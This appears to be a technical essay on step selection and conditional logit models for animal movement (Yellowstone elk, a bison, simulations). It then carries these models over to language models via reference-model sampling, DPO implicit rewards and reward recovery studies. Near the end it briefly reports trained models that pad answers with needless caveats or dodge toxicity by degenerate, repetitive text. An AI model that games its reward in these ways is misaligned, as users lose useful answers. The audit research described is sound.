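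A gamma distribution has a shape k and a scale q, and its mean is kq. The logarithm of its density at step length l is (k − 1) ln l − l/q, plus a constant. Call the provisional values k₀ and q₀. The analyst enters l and ln l as attributes alongside habitat. Without a sampling correction, the two movement coefficients estimate differences between the true kernel and the provisional one:

coefficient on l = 1/q₀ − 1/q

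coefficient on ln l = k − k₀

Rearranging gives the update formulas:

updated scale = 1 / (1/q₀ − coefficient on l)

updated shape = k₀ + coefficient on ln l

Suppose the observed steps average 500 meters and fit a gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale 250. If the regression gives coefficients of 0.0008 per meter for step length and −0.2 for log step length, the updated scale is 1/(0.004 − 0.0008) = 312.5 meters and the updated shape is 1.8. The animal would average 1.8 × 312.5, or about 563 meters per step, if habitat had no influence. Avgar and colleagues expect this average to exceed the observed mean in most cases, because animals linger in habitat they like. A length coefficient of 0.004 or more would make the scale infinite or negative, which would mean something is wrong with the model or there are too few data.

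The method also works for exponential, half-normal and log-normal step lengths, with squared terms where the distribution requires them. The coefficient on the cosine of the turning angle measures how strongly the animal keeps to its heading. Multiplying log step length by an indicator for daytime lets the shape of the step-length distribution differ between day and night.

Avgar and colleagues first simulated an animal that moved exactly according to the fitted model. Its step lengths came from a gamma distribution that depended on the habitat where the step began, and its selection coefficient was 0, 1 or 2. They simulated a million steps for each value and drew ten alternatives per step. The estimates were unbiased for both the full tracks and segments of 100 to 1,000 positions. For the segments, precision improved only slightly beyond about 400 positions.

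Some individual estimates of the movement parameters were still off by as much as 1,000%, even in fairly long segments. Length and log length rise together, so changes in scale and shape are often indistinguishable in a short track. With 999 steps, the correlation between the coefficients for length and log length was between −0.83 and −0.91.

Their other simulation is more informative, because it did not generate the animal's movements from the fitted model. The animal lived on a grid of 11,600 hexagonal cells, and at each time step it either stayed where it was or moved to one of the six neighboring cells. A cell of habitat quality h had a score of exp(h), reduced by a fixed penalty if the animal had to move, so the true selection coefficient was 1. Avgar and colleagues kept only every hundredth position, just as a collar might report every few hours while the animal makes decisions every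 few minutes. This left 1,000 positions per track, and they simulated 1,000 landscapes at each of five levels of patchiness.

The step selection estimates were noticeably larger than 1. The resource selection function, which compares the animal's positions with the whole landscape, gave even higher estimates, ranging from about 1.6 where habitat varied randomly between cells to about 2 where it varied smoothly.

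In the long run, the time this animal spends in a cell is proportional to the cell's own score, exp(h), times the combined score of every cell it can reach from there, including the cell itself. In a smooth landscape the neighbors are about as good as the cell, so the combined score is also proportional to exp(h), and the time is proportional to exp(2h). This is why an analyst who compares used cells with the whole landscape will estimate a coefficient of 2.

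Avgar and colleagues attribute the excess to the difference between a decision made at every tick and a pattern visible every hundred ticks, so they don't regard it as bias. This seems right, but it means that a selection coefficient describes an animal over a particular time interval, and one estimated from hourly positions needn't match one from daily positions. Within the chosen interval, the step selection estimates varied little with the patchiness of the landscape or with the other attributes in the model. The integrated models that included habitat at the end of the step also predicted well where the animal would spend its time in the long run. They scored 0.84 to 0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.37 is the score for assuming that the animal uses all cells equally.

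Ecologists often include the average habitat quality along the straight line between two positions as an attribute, but its coefficient can be misleading. In the patchiest landscapes, when the model also contained habitat at the end of the step but not step length, the coefficient was negative, as if the animal avoided crossing good habitat, even though it was attracted to good habitat at every tick. This happened because an animal that enters a good patch tends to stay there, so steps that cross one and end elsewhere are rare.

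### How many alternatives to draw

The advice to sample at least an eighth of the choice set, and preferably a fourth, comes from experiments in Nerella and Bhat's *A Numerical Analysis of the Effect of Sampling of Alternatives* (2004). Each of 750 simulated travelers chose from 200 alternatives with five attributes, all of which had a true coefficient of 1. For the mixed logit, two of the coefficients varied between travelers, with a mean and variance of 1.

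They then refitted both models on random lists of 5 to 150 alternatives, including the chosen one, and drew new lists ten times at each size. Like Michelot and colleagues, they measured error relative to the estimate from the full choice set. They also repeated the experiment with 100 alternatives. The table gives the mean absolute error of the estimated parameters.

| Alternatives in the list | Logit, 200 available | Logit, 100 available | Mixed logit, 200 available | Mixed logit, 100 available |
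|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.0% | 6.9% | 24.6% | 20.9% |
| 10 | 4.3% | 5.2% | 14.8% | 17.9% |
| 25 | 2.9% | 4.2% | 10.0% | 8.3% |
| 50 | 2.4% | 1.8% | 7.4% | 2.2% |
| 75 | – | 0.8% | – | 0.8% |
| 100 | 1.5% | – | 2.1% | – |
| 150 | 0.8% | – | 1.0% | – |

The plain logit does well even with five alternatives. For short lists, its error depends more on the number of alternatives than on the fraction of the choice set they make up. Ten alternatives are 5% of the larger set and 10% of the smaller one, yet the error is no lower in the smaller set. The fraction has to matter for long lists, because a list that contains every alternative has no error by this measure. The results therefore give little support to the one-eighth rule for very large choice sets, and Nerella and Bhat warn against treating their results as absolute rules.

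The sample of only 750 travelers also limits accuracy. By a rough calculation, each coefficient in this design would have a standard error of about 0.04 or more even with all 200 alternatives. Sampling lists of 25 alternatives adds a root mean square error of 0.035. Once lists reach 25 alternatives, observing more choices is likely to help at least as much as listing more alternatives.

The mixed logit needs much longer lists. With five alternatives, most of its error is bias, which averaging over repeated samples wouldn't remove. Nerella and Bhat call the results of very small samples "garbage" in terms of accuracy, and recommend sampling at least a fourth of the choice set, preferably half or more. Their experiment was a hard case, though, because each traveler made only one choice and the short-list model didn't account for the information in the list about the traveler's tastes.

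Later results are more encouraging. Dekker and Bansal (2021) report in *A Bayesian perspective on sampling of alternatives* that von Haefen and Domanski (2018) found samples as small as 5% of the choice set performed well in latent class models, which divide agents into a few types with different coefficients. Dekker and Bansal regard the balance between computation and sampling error as an empirical matter.

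For a plain logit, it is reasonable to start with a few dozen well-placed alternatives per choice and keep doubling the number until the estimates move by much less than their standard errors. If animals differ in their preferences, Avgar and colleagues recommend fitting a separate model to each one, if there are enough data, and averaging the results. They also urge analysts to simulate the planned analysis before relying on it, because the amount of data needed depends on the attributes, the strength of selection and the movement model.

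### When the chooser obeys the formula

Nerella and Bhat's program adds up the attributes of each alternative, adds Gumbel noise and picks the alternative with the largest total. The logit model assumes that people choose in exactly this way, so the plain logit could go wrong only if there were too few choices or alternatives. Its good performance therefore isn't evidence that real travelers choose this way.

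Researchers can also program a chooser that violates an assumption, as Avgar and colleagues did with the animal on the grid. Guevara did something similar when testing whether a person's past choices can serve as the alternatives. The proof that they can assumes that each option's attributes stay the same from one occasion to the next. When Guevara let the attributes vary, as prices and waiting times do, the method no longer recovered the true parameters.

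The analyst can also assume the wrong form for a preference. Fronville and colleagues describe an animal that prefers moderate plant cover, because open ground exposes it to predators and dense vegetation slows it down. If the analyst enters cover as a single linear attribute, the coefficient may be close to zero with a narrow confidence interval, although the animal has a strong preference. Adding the square of cover would reveal the preference, but the analyst has to think of adding it. Simulating an animal with a linear preference would not expose the problem.

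Simulations like these can measure how much a given violation of the model's assumptions harms the estimates, but not whether a real animal or AI system violates them in that way. A language model trained to have known preferences is a harder test of the method, because nobody writes its choice rule as a formula.

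## Field studies of animals

Nobody knows the true coefficients for a wild elk, so ecologists can't check an estimate against them as they could in a simulation. Ecologists can only test whether the estimate changes under other reasonable assumptions and whether it predicts movements that weren't used to fit the model.

### Elk and wolves in Yellowstone

Yellowstone National Park had no wolves between 1927 and 1995, and hardly any young aspen there grew into full-sized trees during that time. A few years after wolves returned in 1995–96, researchers found fewer elk droppings in areas that wolves used heavily, and longer aspen shoots in some of the stands there. The wolves might have helped the aspen by killing elk or by changing where elk go. *Wolves Influence Elk Movements* (Fortin, Beyer and colleagues, 2005) tested the second explanation with a step selection function.

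GPS collars on 13 female elk recorded a position every five hours over parts of two winters, from February 2001 to February 2002, which gave 7,600 steps. For each step, Fortin and colleagues drew 200 alternatives from the same starting point. They drew the length and the turning angle separately, since the two were almost uncorrelated. For each elk, they used the average distributions of the other collared elk, because an elk's own steps already reflect the choices under study. They limited the lengths to 3,000 meters, which covered 99% of the observed steps.

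They needed so many alternatives because aspen covers less than 1% of the landscape. Even at 1%, a set of 20 alternatives would contain no aspen 82% of the time. They could instead have oversampled aspen and applied the sampling correction.

The attributes included the cover where the step ended, the share of the step's straight line that ran through conifer forest, and whether that line crossed a slope steeper than about 65 degrees. To measure exposure to wolves, Fortin and colleagues smoothed the locations of radio-collared packs into a map for each winter and averaged the map's values along the step. The table gives the main coefficients, with open ground as the reference for cover.

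| Attribute | Coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Step ends in aspen | 0.338 | 0.160 |
| Step ends in conifer forest | −0.289 | 0.059 |
| Share of the step in conifer forest (0 to 1) | −0.770 | 0.105 |
| Steep slope on the way | −2.189 | 0.443 |
| Wolf index, cubed | 0.240 | 0.214 |
| Ends in aspen × wolf index cubed | −0.885 | 0.406 |
| Ends in conifer × wolf index cubed | 0.313 | 0.171 |

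Where there are no wolves, elk prefer to end a step in aspen, then on open ground, then in conifers. The aspen coefficient falls as wolf use rises, and drops below that of open ground at a wolf-use index of about 0.7. Just below an index of 1, elk begin to prefer conifers to open ground. At 1.4, the top of the range, an aspen endpoint scores 0.12 times as high as an open one, and a conifer endpoint 1.8 times as high as an open one. The elk did not avoid wolf areas as such. Fortin and colleagues conclude that wolves protect aspen at least partly by changing which cover elk choose.

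The evidence for this switch is moderate. The p-value is 0.03 for the interaction between wolves and aspen and 0.06 for the one between wolves and conifers. Fortin and colleagues cubed the index because this raised the test statistic for the wolf variables by 25%, so both p-values are probably somewhat too low. They were more careful about the standard errors. Successive steps resembled one another for about three days, so they divided the tracks into 94 blocks separated by longer gaps and estimated the standard errors from the differences between blocks, which roughly doubled some of the errors.

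A seasonal map of wolves also can't separate the effect of wolves from the effects of other differences between the places wolves use and the places they don't. *Elk prefer grassland meadows* (Bulletin of the Ecological Society of America, 2005) describes another study in the Yellowstone ecosystem with a better design for this purpose. Wolves regularly moved in and out of four valleys, so the researchers could compare the same elk on days with and without wolves. The elk preferred grassland meadows when wolves were absent and avoided them when wolves were present, which fits the shift from open ground to conifers. Neither result necessarily describes Yellowstone's elk today. Boyce (2018) writes in *Wolves for Yellowstone* that grizzly bears, cougars and bison have since made the system increasingly complex.

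### How to read exp(β)

A coefficient of 0.338 is easier to understand as exp(0.338) = 1.40. Avgar, Lele and colleagues (2017) call this ratio "relative selection strength" in their paper *Relative Selection Strength*. It compares two places that are alike in every other attribute in the model and equally available, meaning that the animal could reach both by steps of the same length. Without wolves, an elk is 1.40 times as likely to go to the aspen location as to the open one.

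The ratio doesn't show how often the animal goes to either place. If aspen makes up 1% of the reachable land and the rest is open, a ratio of 1.40 means about 1.4% of steps end in aspen. Avgar and colleagues give the example of four locations with selection probabilities of 0.90, 0.18, 0.005 and 0.001. The ratio is 5 for both the first pair and the last pair, but the difference between 0.90 and 0.18 matters far more to land managers.

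The elk model has separate coefficients for ending a step in conifer forest and for walking through it, and an elk that does the first has usually done the second. Without wolves, a step that lies entirely in conifers has exp(−0.289 − 0.770) = 0.35 times the score of one that lies entirely in the open. At the highest wolf index the ratio rises to 0.82, so an elk choosing between these two steps would still slightly favour the open. The preference for conifers where wolves are common therefore applies to a choice between two steps with equal amounts of conifer forest on the way.

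When two attributes interact, no single ratio describes the effect of either one. Avgar and colleagues analyzed 31 female elk in Colorado during the hunting season, using distance to off-highway roads and an index of how suitable the habitat is apart from that distance. In their exponential model, each extra kilometer from a road multiplies selection by exp(0.428 − 0.406 × suitability). This factor is 1.53 where suitability is 0 and 1.02 where it is 1, so elk seem to avoid roads mainly in poor habitat.

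They also fitted a logistic function to the same data. The interaction was positive in that model, and roads had almost no effect in the poorest habitat. The logistic model's AIC was better by 416 points, a very large difference. AIC is twice the number of parameters minus twice the log-likelihood, so lower is better. But Northrup, Vander Wal and colleagues (2021), in *Conceptual and methodological advances in habitat-selection modeling*, advise against logistic models of this kind because the estimated probabilities are reliable only if the assumed formula is exactly right. The claim that elk avoid roads mainly in poor habitat is therefore uncertain until someone settles which form to use.

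### A bison that feeds and travels

An animal that is feeding may treat a meadow differently from one that is passing through, and a single coefficient averages over both. Nicosia, Duchesne and colleagues (2016) estimated separate coefficients for the two behaviors in *A Multi-State Conditional Logistic Regression Model for the Analysis of Animal Movement*. They followed one bison in Prince Albert National Park, Canada, for 3,073 hourly steps between November 2013 and April 2014.

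Nicosia and colleagues' model of bison movement has two states, which the analyst can't observe. Each state has its own conditional logit, with separate movement and selection coefficients, and the bison may switch states every hour. The likelihood of a step is the average of the two logit probabilities, weighted by how probable each state is given the earlier steps. Nicosia and colleagues drew 500 alternatives per step, because 20 had given poor estimates in their simulations.

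| Attribute | Encamped state (standard error) | Exploratory state (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its direction | −0.55 (0.05) | 0.32 (0.05) |
| Meadow | 0.41 (0.09) | 1.67 (0.09) |
| Road | −0.25 (1.49) | 1.53 (0.39) |
| Water | −0.13 (0.30) | −1.21 (0.37) |
| Deciduous forest | 0.06 (0.10) | −0.50 (0.10) |

The average step of the fitted movement kernel is about 16 times as long in the exploratory state as in the encamped state. The bison spent roughly 60% of its time in the exploratory state. It was exp(1.67) = 5.3 times as likely to choose a meadow as the reference habitat, mixed and conifer forest, when exploring, but only 1.5 times as likely when encamped. Nicosia and colleagues conclude that bison travel selectively along meadows and roads.

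It is less clear that the bison's preferences differ between the states. Multiplying all four exploratory habitat coefficients by a quarter gives 0.42, 0.38, −0.30 and −0.13, each within two standard errors of the corresponding encamped estimate. A change of scale alone could therefore explain the difference, because the bison may have the same preferences in both states but choose less consistently when encamped. The encamped estimates for roads and water are also very uncertain, as expected when an animal's steps are so short that most of the places it could reach are similar.

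### Differences between animals

Individual animals may have different preferences, and an average can hide them. *Habitat selection of female sharp-tailed grouse in grasslands managed for livestock production* found no attribute with a clear population-level effect within the birds' home ranges. But individual coefficients varied widely, and about as many birds selected for a given habitat as against it. The lack of a clear average effect therefore doesn't mean that individual grouse had no preferences.

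A model with random effects gives animal c the coefficient β + b_c, where β is the population mean and b_c comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The analyst estimates β and σ. If σ is near zero, the animals have nearly the same preference, and if it is large compared with β, some of them probably have the opposite preference from the average. Estimating σ is better than using the spread of estimates made separately for each animal, because those estimates would differ through noise even if the animals were identical.

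Craiu, Duchesne and colleagues (2011), in *Conditional Logistic Regression With Longitudinal Follow-up and Individual-Level Random Coefficients*, estimate a conditional logistic regression with random coefficients in two steps. They had data on pairs of bison that roamed together, and each set consisted of the two places the pair visited and ten sampled ones. Fitting all the data at once did not converge, so they ran an ordinary conditional logistic regression for each pair, then treated the coefficients as noisy measurements drawn from the population distribution. This works when each animal or pair supplies many choices, and most of the bison pairs had more than a hundred sets.

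In the second step, an estimate with standard error r gets a weight of about 1/(σ² + r²). Suppose σ is 0.5, and one animal's coefficient has a standard error of 0.1, while another's has a standard error of 0.5 because its collar failed early. The weights are 3.8 and 2, so the well-tracked animal counts about twice as much. A regression that pooled all the steps and ignored individual differences would give that animal roughly 25 times the weight of the other, and the "population" estimate would mostly describe it.

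Ecologists can also study the differences between individual animals. In *Applications of step-selection functions in ecology and conservation*, Thurfjell, Ciuti and Boyce (2014) suggest regressing each animal's coefficients on its age, or comparing the coefficients of mothers with those of females without offspring. Northrup and colleagues add that such comparisons should account for the uncertainty in each coefficient, which many studies leave out.

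### What the animal could have done

All of these estimates depend on what the analyst assumed was available to the animals. Northrup and colleagues say that a researcher will never truly know what was available, and that adding "conditional on availability" to the conclusions isn't enough if large areas were out of reach.

Suppose an elk has 40 hectares of meadow and 60 hectares of forest within an hour's walk, but 30 hectares of the meadow lie behind a fence it can't cross. If the elk is indifferent between the two habitats, it spreads its steps evenly over the 10 hectares of meadow and 60 of forest it can reach. An analyst who doesn't know about the fence will see that the elk uses meadow only a quarter as heavily per hectare as forest, and will estimate a meadow coefficient of ln(1/4) = −1.39. Recording more steps or sampling more alternatives would only make the analyst more confident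 that the elk dislikes meadows.

An animal's limited range of movement can also be mistaken for avoidance. If an animal in a wood rarely goes further than 200 meters in an hour and the nearest meadow is 500 meters away, it will almost never reach the meadow. An analyst who samples alternative locations evenly within a kilometer and leaves distance out of the model will conclude that the animal avoids meadows. Fortin and colleagues make a similar point about steep slopes. If the sampled steps are longer than the real ones, they will cross more steep slopes, and the animal will seem to avoid slopes even if it ignores them.

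They therefore drew lengths from observed steps, but those lengths reflect habitat as well as ease of movement. Using other elk's steps doesn't remove this bias, because those elk live in the same landscape and have the same reasons to stop at a good patch or turn back at a cliff.

The time between recorded positions also affects which places appear to be available to the animal. Thurfjell and colleagues imagine an animal that patrols an area without ever crossing the roads around it. With a position every 15 or 30 minutes, none of its steps cross a road while many sampled steps do, and the analyst correctly concludes that the animal avoids roads. At 45 or 60 minutes, the straight lines between positions start to cross roads that the animal walked around, and the analysis may no longer detect the avoidance. At one minute, the steps are so short that neither the real nor the sampled ones reach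 a road, so the data contain no information about roads.

Even a barrier that the analyst has mapped can be hard to interpret. In the elk study, a steep slope along a step cut the step's score by 89%. The coefficient would be the same whether elk dislike such slopes or are unable to climb most of them. This hardly matters for predicting where elk go, but it matters a good deal for inferring what they want.

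### When habitat is common, and when attributes overlap

Selection can also change with how common a habitat is, which ecologists call a functional response. Suppose an animal needs to spend half the day grazing in meadows, however much meadow there is. If meadow covers 20% of the land, its coefficient is ln 4 = 1.39. At 50% cover it is 0, and at 80% it is −1.39. The animal's needs and schedule are the same in all three places, but it appears to prefer meadows in the first and avoid them in the third. This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), because the odds of choosing a given hectare of meadow over a given hectare of forest depend on how much of each surrounds them.

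Analysts can model a functional response by multiplying the habitat attribute by the habitat's local abundance. *Holling meets habitat selection* instead models roe deer's use of a habitat directly as a curve, with one parameter for the habitat's attractiveness and another for the maximum share of use it can reach. The animal with the fixed timetable would have a maximum of one half everywhere, which describes it better than three different selection coefficients do. But Northrup and colleagues caution that several kinds of behavior can produce the same functional response. For instance, conifer forest may protect animals only in large tracts, and food may be more attractive when cover is nearby.

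Correlated attributes cause another kind of ambiguity. The elk study estimated that steps become more attractive with distance from the nearest road up to 6.6 kilometers, and less attractive beyond that. Yellowstone's roads follow the valley bottom, so an elk that moves farther from them also has to climb into colder mountains with deeper snow. Fortin and colleagues reasonably interpreted the curve as a compromise between avoiding people and staying in the valley. Only four of the 13 elk ever went more than 6.6 kilometers from a road, so the estimated decline beyond that distance is based on little data.

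If two attributes are too strongly correlated, researchers can't tell from the data which one the animal responds to. In the grouse study, the share of grassland was correlated with both the share of cropland and the density of habitat edges, and the researchers kept only grassland in the model. Any response to cropland or edges then becomes part of the grassland coefficient. Avgar and colleagues point out that an attribute's coefficient almost always depends on what else is in the model, so a ratio from one study shouldn't be applied to another without care.

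### What analysts can do about it

Researchers usually address this circularity by estimating movement and habitat selection together, as in integrated step selection analysis. Michelot and colleagues explain that the sampled points are then only a numerical tool, and the fitted movement kernel determines how accessible each place is.

The kernel must then describe the animal's movement well, and analysts can compare several. Michelot and colleagues compared four kernels, fitting each to the red deer's positions, recorded every six hours. All four models had the same habitat term, forest cover.

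| Step length | Turning angle | AIC |
|---|---|---|
| Weibull | Wrapped Cauchy | 2,500 |
| Gamma | Uniform | 2,507 |
| Gamma | Von Mises | 2,509 |
| Exponential | Uniform | 2,521 |

Replacing the exponential distribution with the more flexible gamma improved the AIC by 14 points. Adding a von Mises distribution for the turning angle made it 2 points worse, which is the penalty for one extra parameter, so it hardly improved the fit. The best-scoring model changed both distributions at once, and the table doesn't show which change helped. Every model had the same habitat term, so the comparison is also not evidence that the deer responds to forest cover. An analyst interested in preferences would learn more by checking whether the forest coefficient stays the same across the four models.

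Joint estimation doesn't solve the fence problem. A kernel based on distance and turning angle treats the meadows behind and in front of the fence as equally accessible, so the model still attributes the fence's effect to the habitat. The analyst has to know about the fence and either exclude the land behind it or include crossing it as an attribute. Joint estimation is also harder to combine with random effects. Northrup and colleagues cite simulations in which including step length biased the estimates of how much individual animals differ, for reasons nobody has yet explained.

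Northrup and colleagues also recommend repeating the analysis with several definitions of availability and having more confidence in responses that stay the same. *Individual and Temporal Variation in Habitat Association of an Alien Carnivore*, a study of raccoon dogs, repeated the analysis at two spatial scales because dispersing animals have no settled home range to sample from. Results can differ between scales without either being wrong, since an animal may choose a home range full of forest and then move around within it without regard to trees.

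This check is different from adding sampled points until the coefficients stabilize. *Open habitats and species differences shape space use*, a study of semi-feral cattle and horses in Denmark, used that second method, with 20 random locations for each observed one. Stable coefficients show that the sample is large enough to represent the area the analyst chose, but not that the animals could use all of that area.

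The most direct way to test a model is to predict steps that the analyst left out when fitting it. In k-fold cross-validation, the analyst splits the data into, for example, five parts, fits the model to four of them and checks whether the animal's actual steps in the fifth tend to score higher than the alternatives. The analyst repeats this until each part has been the test set once. Thurfjell and colleagues listed 14 studies that had used step selection functions by early 2014. Only three of them, two on moose and one on lynx, had validated their models. The original elk study had not.

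Validation on steps from the same place can expose an overfitted model, but it can't show that a preference is real. In the fence example, the false coefficient of −1.39 predicts the held-out steps better than the true value of zero, because the fence was there for those steps too. The analyst could discover the mistake only by testing the model where there is no fence, or after the fence comes down. Northrup and colleagues note that selection functions typically predict well only in the areas where researchers fitted them.

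## Applying the estimator to an AI system when the developer supplies the alternatives

Ecologists never know for certain what else an elk could have done, but the developer of a language model can write the options, put the model in the same situation a thousand times, and read the internal scores that determine its answer. There are three ways to use this access, and they estimate different things.

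| Design | Alternatives | Sampling correction | What the coefficients describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model picks from a menu | The listed options | Not needed | Choices from menus of this kind |
| The model acts freely | Actions the analyst samples, usually from another model | Depends on the question | How the model differs from the source of the alternatives |
| The analyst reads the scores of the answers | The listed options | Not needed | The same as for a menu, without the noise from sampling answers |

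### Choosing from a menu

In the simplest design, the developer lists some options and the model picks one. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, offered pairs of investment portfolios to twelve models in June 2026. In one pair, Option A has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and Option B has 12% and 20%. The prompt ends with "I choose Option", so the next token (the unit of text a model produces in one step) is the model's choice.

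The choice set here is the menu of two portfolios, so the sum in the conditional logit runs over two options. Buchanan and Foster picked the portfolios from a much larger pool, but the analyst needs no sampling correction because the model was never offered the rest of the pool.

But the menu is also part of the model's input, and Buchanan and Foster found that a model's score for one option often depends on the others. The wording around the options matters too. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave descriptions of patients to GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama-4 Scout, and asked each model to diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. When the prompt also stated the probability of illness, the models deferred less, so their estimated disutility from deferring rose. This happened even when the same model had supplied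 that probability in a separate session.

The coefficients therefore describe the system's choices from the kinds of sets of alternatives the developer supplied, presented the way the developer presented them. Further tests would be needed to show whether they also describe anything more general.

### Sampling what the model might have done

An AI agent usually acts without a list of options to choose from. A coding agent fixing a bug, for example, can write almost anything. The analyst could treat the agent like a tracked animal by recording what it did and sampling other things it might have done.

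Drawing the alternatives from the model itself doesn't work. Suppose that in 90% of runs, a coding agent runs the tests before submitting its work. For each run, the analyst draws one alternative from the same model with the same prompt, so 90% of the alternatives also include testing. In 9% of the pairs, only the original run includes testing, and in another 9%, only the alternative does. The estimated coefficient for testing is therefore ln(9/9) = 0, even though the agent nearly always tests.

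The same happens with every other attribute. The uncorrected regression estimates ln(p/q), where p is the agent's distribution and q is the sampling distribution. Here p and q are the same, so all the coefficients are zero apart from noise.

Changing the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random as it rises, gives intermediate results. If the action is a single token and the agent acts at temperature 1, every coefficient comes out at half its value when the analyst draws alternatives at temperature 2, and at 90% of its value when the analyst draws them at temperature 10.

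The sampling correction doesn't really fix the design. If an analyst knows the probability q of each run and adds −ln q to its score, the coefficients will no longer be zero. But all the information then comes from the values of ln q, because knowing which run was the original adds none. The coefficients would also be relative to a baseline in which every possible string of text is equally available. Most such strings are gibberish, and a long answer is less probable than a short one simply because it contains more tokens. Text has no equivalent of the map on which an ecologist can count hectares of forest.

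A more useful choice is to draw the alternatives from a different model, called the reference model. If the reference model runs the tests 60% of the time, then only the agent runs them in 36% of pairs (0.9 × 0.4), and only the reference model does in 6% (0.1 × 0.6). The coefficient is ln(36/6) = 1.79. If the reference model runs the tests 95% of the time, the coefficient is ln(4.5/9.5) = −0.75, even though the agent's behavior is the same. The coefficient measures the difference between the two models, so it is zero for any habit they share equally.

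Developers often want to know this difference. The coefficients describe what a round of training changed if the reference is the model from before that training. They describe the effect of an instruction in the prompt if the reference is the same model with that instruction removed.

### Inverse reinforcement learning and implicit rewards

Researchers in robotics have dealt with a very similar sampling problem. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward or cost that would explain an agent's behavior. In one common version, the probability of a trajectory (a whole sequence of states and actions) is proportional to exp(−cost). The analyst can't sum over all possible trajectories, so they have to sample some.

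*Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) weights each sampled trajectory by 1/q, which is the sampling correction in different notation. The paper shows that dropping these weights, as some earlier researchers had suggested, gives inconsistent estimates. With small batches, the method also had to include the demonstrated trajectories among the sampled ones, because otherwise the objective often grew without limit. The step selection likelihood fails in the same way if the analyst leaves the chosen location out of the sum.

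Guided cost learning also keeps retraining its sampler so that q moves towards the distribution of the demonstrations. This makes the sampled trajectories more informative, but without the weights it would lead to the zero result. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) describes the task as classification. The best possible classifier gives a trajectory a probability of p/(p + q) of coming from the agent, which is one half everywhere if the agent and the sampler have the same distribution. If the analyst subtracts ln q from the classifier's input, the best cost function no longer depends on the sampler.

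For language models, the reference model has a natural role because of how developers train them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a developer first trains a reward model to predict which responses people prefer. The developer then trains the language model to produce responses with a high reward, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. If λ is the strength of the penalty, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the best possible outcome of this training as

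π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/λ) / Z

where y is a response, r(y) is its reward, π and π_ref are the probabilities of the response under the trained and the reference model, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one for each prompt.

This has the same form as a step selection function. The reference model takes the place of the movement kernel, since it gives the distribution of responses if the reward had no influence, and exp(r/λ) takes the place of habitat selection. The developer still has the reference model, so it can draw alternatives from the exact kernel and avoid the bias that Michelot and colleagues describe in kernels estimated beforehand. These alternatives need no further correction.

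Rearranging the formula gives the reward:

r(y) = λ ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)] + λ ln Z

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when an analyst compares responses. Direct preference optimization uses this cancellation to train a language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. The first term is called the model's implicit reward. An analyst who can run both models can compute it exactly for any response and regress it on the response's attributes, without sampling alternatives. Sampling is useful when the analyst has only the models' text. In that case, the regression estimates r/λ, so the penalty strength λ is another unknown scale.

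At least two studies have used this design on language models. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) took one response from a trained model and four from its reference model for each prompt, then fitted a reward function to identify the trained model's response. Their likelihood is the conditional logit, with a neural network in place of βx. They tested the method on versions of Llama-2-7B that they had trained with five known reward models. The rank correlation between the recovered and true rewards was 0.81 to 0.89, and results were similar with Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. The correlation was 0.86 with one alternative per prompt and 0.90 with sixteen, so a short list was enough here too.

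A reward function with 98 million parameters doesn't show which attributes matter. Beigi and colleagues therefore broke it down with a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses a network's activity as a small number of active features. In a model that had learned to favor long answers, they identified 22 suspicious features, including needless caveats and restatements of the same point. To find these features, they needed responses they already knew were bad.

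Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, used a simpler statistical model, closer to the ecologists' regression. They compared one response from the trained model with one from the reference model and gave each feature a linear weight. They applied this to versions of Pythia, SmolLM and Llama with up to 8 billion parameters, most of them trained to avoid toxic language. Their group had made the same comparison on two small Pythia models in *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024), but with a loss function that isn't a logit.

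Bou and colleagues were mainly concerned that many different weights can explain the same behavior. They estimated a probability distribution over the weights, adding data in five rounds, and then used the average weights as a reward to train the original model. With the weights from the first round, the model learned to avoid toxic words by repeating itself, losing the topic and breaking off mid-sentence. With the weights from later rounds, it wrote fluent and relevant text. So weights that distinguish two models' responses fairly well can still describe poorly what the training rewarded, and this may only become visible when another model optimizes for them.

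Both studies concern single written responses. Nobody appears to have used sampled alternatives to estimate how an AI agent weighs named attributes of its actions, such as their cost or the risk of deleting data.

### Reading the scores of the answers

When the model picks from a menu, the analyst may not need to observe any choices. At each step, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The software then draws the next token with probability

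P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

where uᵢ is the score of token i, τ is the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. This rule is called softmax. Suppose the menu has two options, A and B. The probability that the model answers A, given that it answers with one of the two letters, is P(A) divided by P(A) + P(B). The sum over the vocabulary cancels, which leaves

P(A, given A or B) = exp(u_A/τ) / [exp(u_A/τ) + exp(u_B/τ)]

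This is a conditional logit with u in place of βx and a scale of 1/τ. Drawing a token this way is equivalent to adding Gumbel noise, multiplied by τ, to every score and choosing the token with the highest total. Buchanan and Foster point out that the analyst can read the systematic part of utility directly here, while an economist has to infer it from choices.

The equivalence is exact, but it is weaker evidence of a preference than it may seem. Any set of positive probabilities has this form, because their logarithms can serve as the scores. Within one prompt, independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) therefore holds automatically. A preference requires the scores to depend on the options' attributes in a stable way across menus, and softmax doesn't guarantee that.

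Buchanan and Foster tested a particular form of dependence. They assumed that a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ has the value

V = μ − a(σ² + μ²)

where a measures risk aversion, and that the difference between the scores of A and B is κ times the difference in value. For the seven models whose scores they could read, this formula explained between 89% and 98% of the variation in the score differences, after correction for position effects. All twelve models were risk-averse, with a between 0.003 and 0.011. They differed much more in κ, which ranged from 0.039 for Llama 3.1 8B to 1.482 for Gemma 4 31B.

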